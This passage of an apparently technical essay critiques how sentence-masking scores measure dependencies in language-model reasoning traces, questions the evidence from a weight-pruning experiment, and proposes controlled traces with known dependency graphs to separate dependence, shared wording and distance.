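$$E(k) = E_{\text{raw}}(k) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} E_{\text{raw}}(j)$$

If the first three raw scores are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, the third sentence's corrected score is 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03. The first sentence has nothing before it and keeps its 0.08.

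Their reason is that an earlier sentence can affect more of the later text. But the raw score is already an average, so having more later tokens doesn't in itself increase it. Nearness favours late sentences instead, because all the text that follows them is close.

If each sentence in a trace of eleven equally long sentences affects the next by 0.20 nats and all later ones by 0.02, the effect depends only on distance, so no sentence should score higher than another. But the raw scores rise from 0.038 for the first sentence to 0.20 for the tenth. After the OBC-Prune correction, the second sentence scores 0.002 and the tenth 0.141, so the correction doesn't remove the effect of distance. Dividing each effect by the average at its distance would give every pair a ratio of exactly 1. The correction also yields only one score per sentence, so it can't identify links between particular sentences.

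The scores might still be useful for deciding which weights to remove from a model. Nguyen and colleagues collected 128 problems that the model solves only some of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. When they chose which weights to remove, they gave important sentences in the correct traces more influence and those in the incorrect traces less. With half the weights removed, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 48.1% on a programming test, compared with 41.7% for the best alternative choice of traces.

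This is the kind of practical test that Zhou and Shah recommend, but it provides little evidence about masking. The method converts the corrected scores into shares that sum to one across the trace, and gives each token in a correct trace a weight of one plus twice its sentence's share. If 99 sentences score 0 and one scores 0.1, the higher-scoring sentence gets a weight of 1.022 and the others get 1.020. Unless some scores are several nats higher than the rest, all the sentences count almost equally. Accuracy also stayed stable when Nguyen and colleagues varied the settings that control the weights. The gains may come more from the choice of traces than from the masking scores. Repeating the experiment with the scores shuffled between sentences would show whether the scores matter.

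### Traces with a known dependency graph

The dispute calls for traces in which researchers know what each step needs and can vary distance and wording separately. Suppose the target is "One more than the price of the red box is 5", and researchers place each of these sentences at the same distance before it:

| | Shares wording with the target | Shares little wording |
|---|---|---|
| Target needs it | "The price of the red box is 4." | "Anyone who buys red pays 4 in total." |
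| Target doesn't need it | "The price of the blue box is 9." | "About 9 people came in before noon today." |

The price of the red box appears elsewhere in the trace in versions where the tested sentence isn't needed, and only in that sentence in the others. Researchers can confirm that the model uses it by changing the 4 to a 6 and checking that the model predicts 7. This shows that the model itself depends on the sentence, which an annotated link does not show.

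Sentence pairs the same distance apart can be sorted into four groups by whether the later sentence depends on the earlier one and whether the two share wording. If the scores track dependence, the dependent pairs should score higher. If they track copying, the pairs that share wording should score higher. If only distance matters, all four groups should score about the same. Suppose dependent pairs score 0.30 nats with shared wording and 0.20 without, while the other pairs score 0.12 and 0.02. Dependence then adds 0.18 nats on average, and shared wording adds 0.10. Repeating the test at distances of 1, 5 and 20 sentences would show whether the effect of dependence persists over long gaps.

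*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* provides some of the materials and methods for such a test. Its researchers wrote 400 artificial problems, including sums with three or four chained operations and classification tasks with three independent clues. In a separate experiment, they shuffled the sentences of real traces and compared the final answer's attention to the original and shuffled versions to separate the effects of meaning and position. A masking study could likewise shuffle the independent facts in an artificial trace, which would change their distances to the target but not their wording or which ones the target needs.

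Success on short, artificial traces might not carry over to ones with hundreds of sentences and frequent backtracking. Researchers could partly close that gap by planting an invented fact in a long natural trace, along with a later step that needs it and a similarly worded decoy at the same distance from that step. If masking reliably separated the fact from the decoy, the mismatch in *ReasoningFlow* would probably reflect the annotations, or links in the text that the models didn't use. If it did so only for neighbouring sentences, researchers would have little reason to trust the distant links that make masking matrices interesting.
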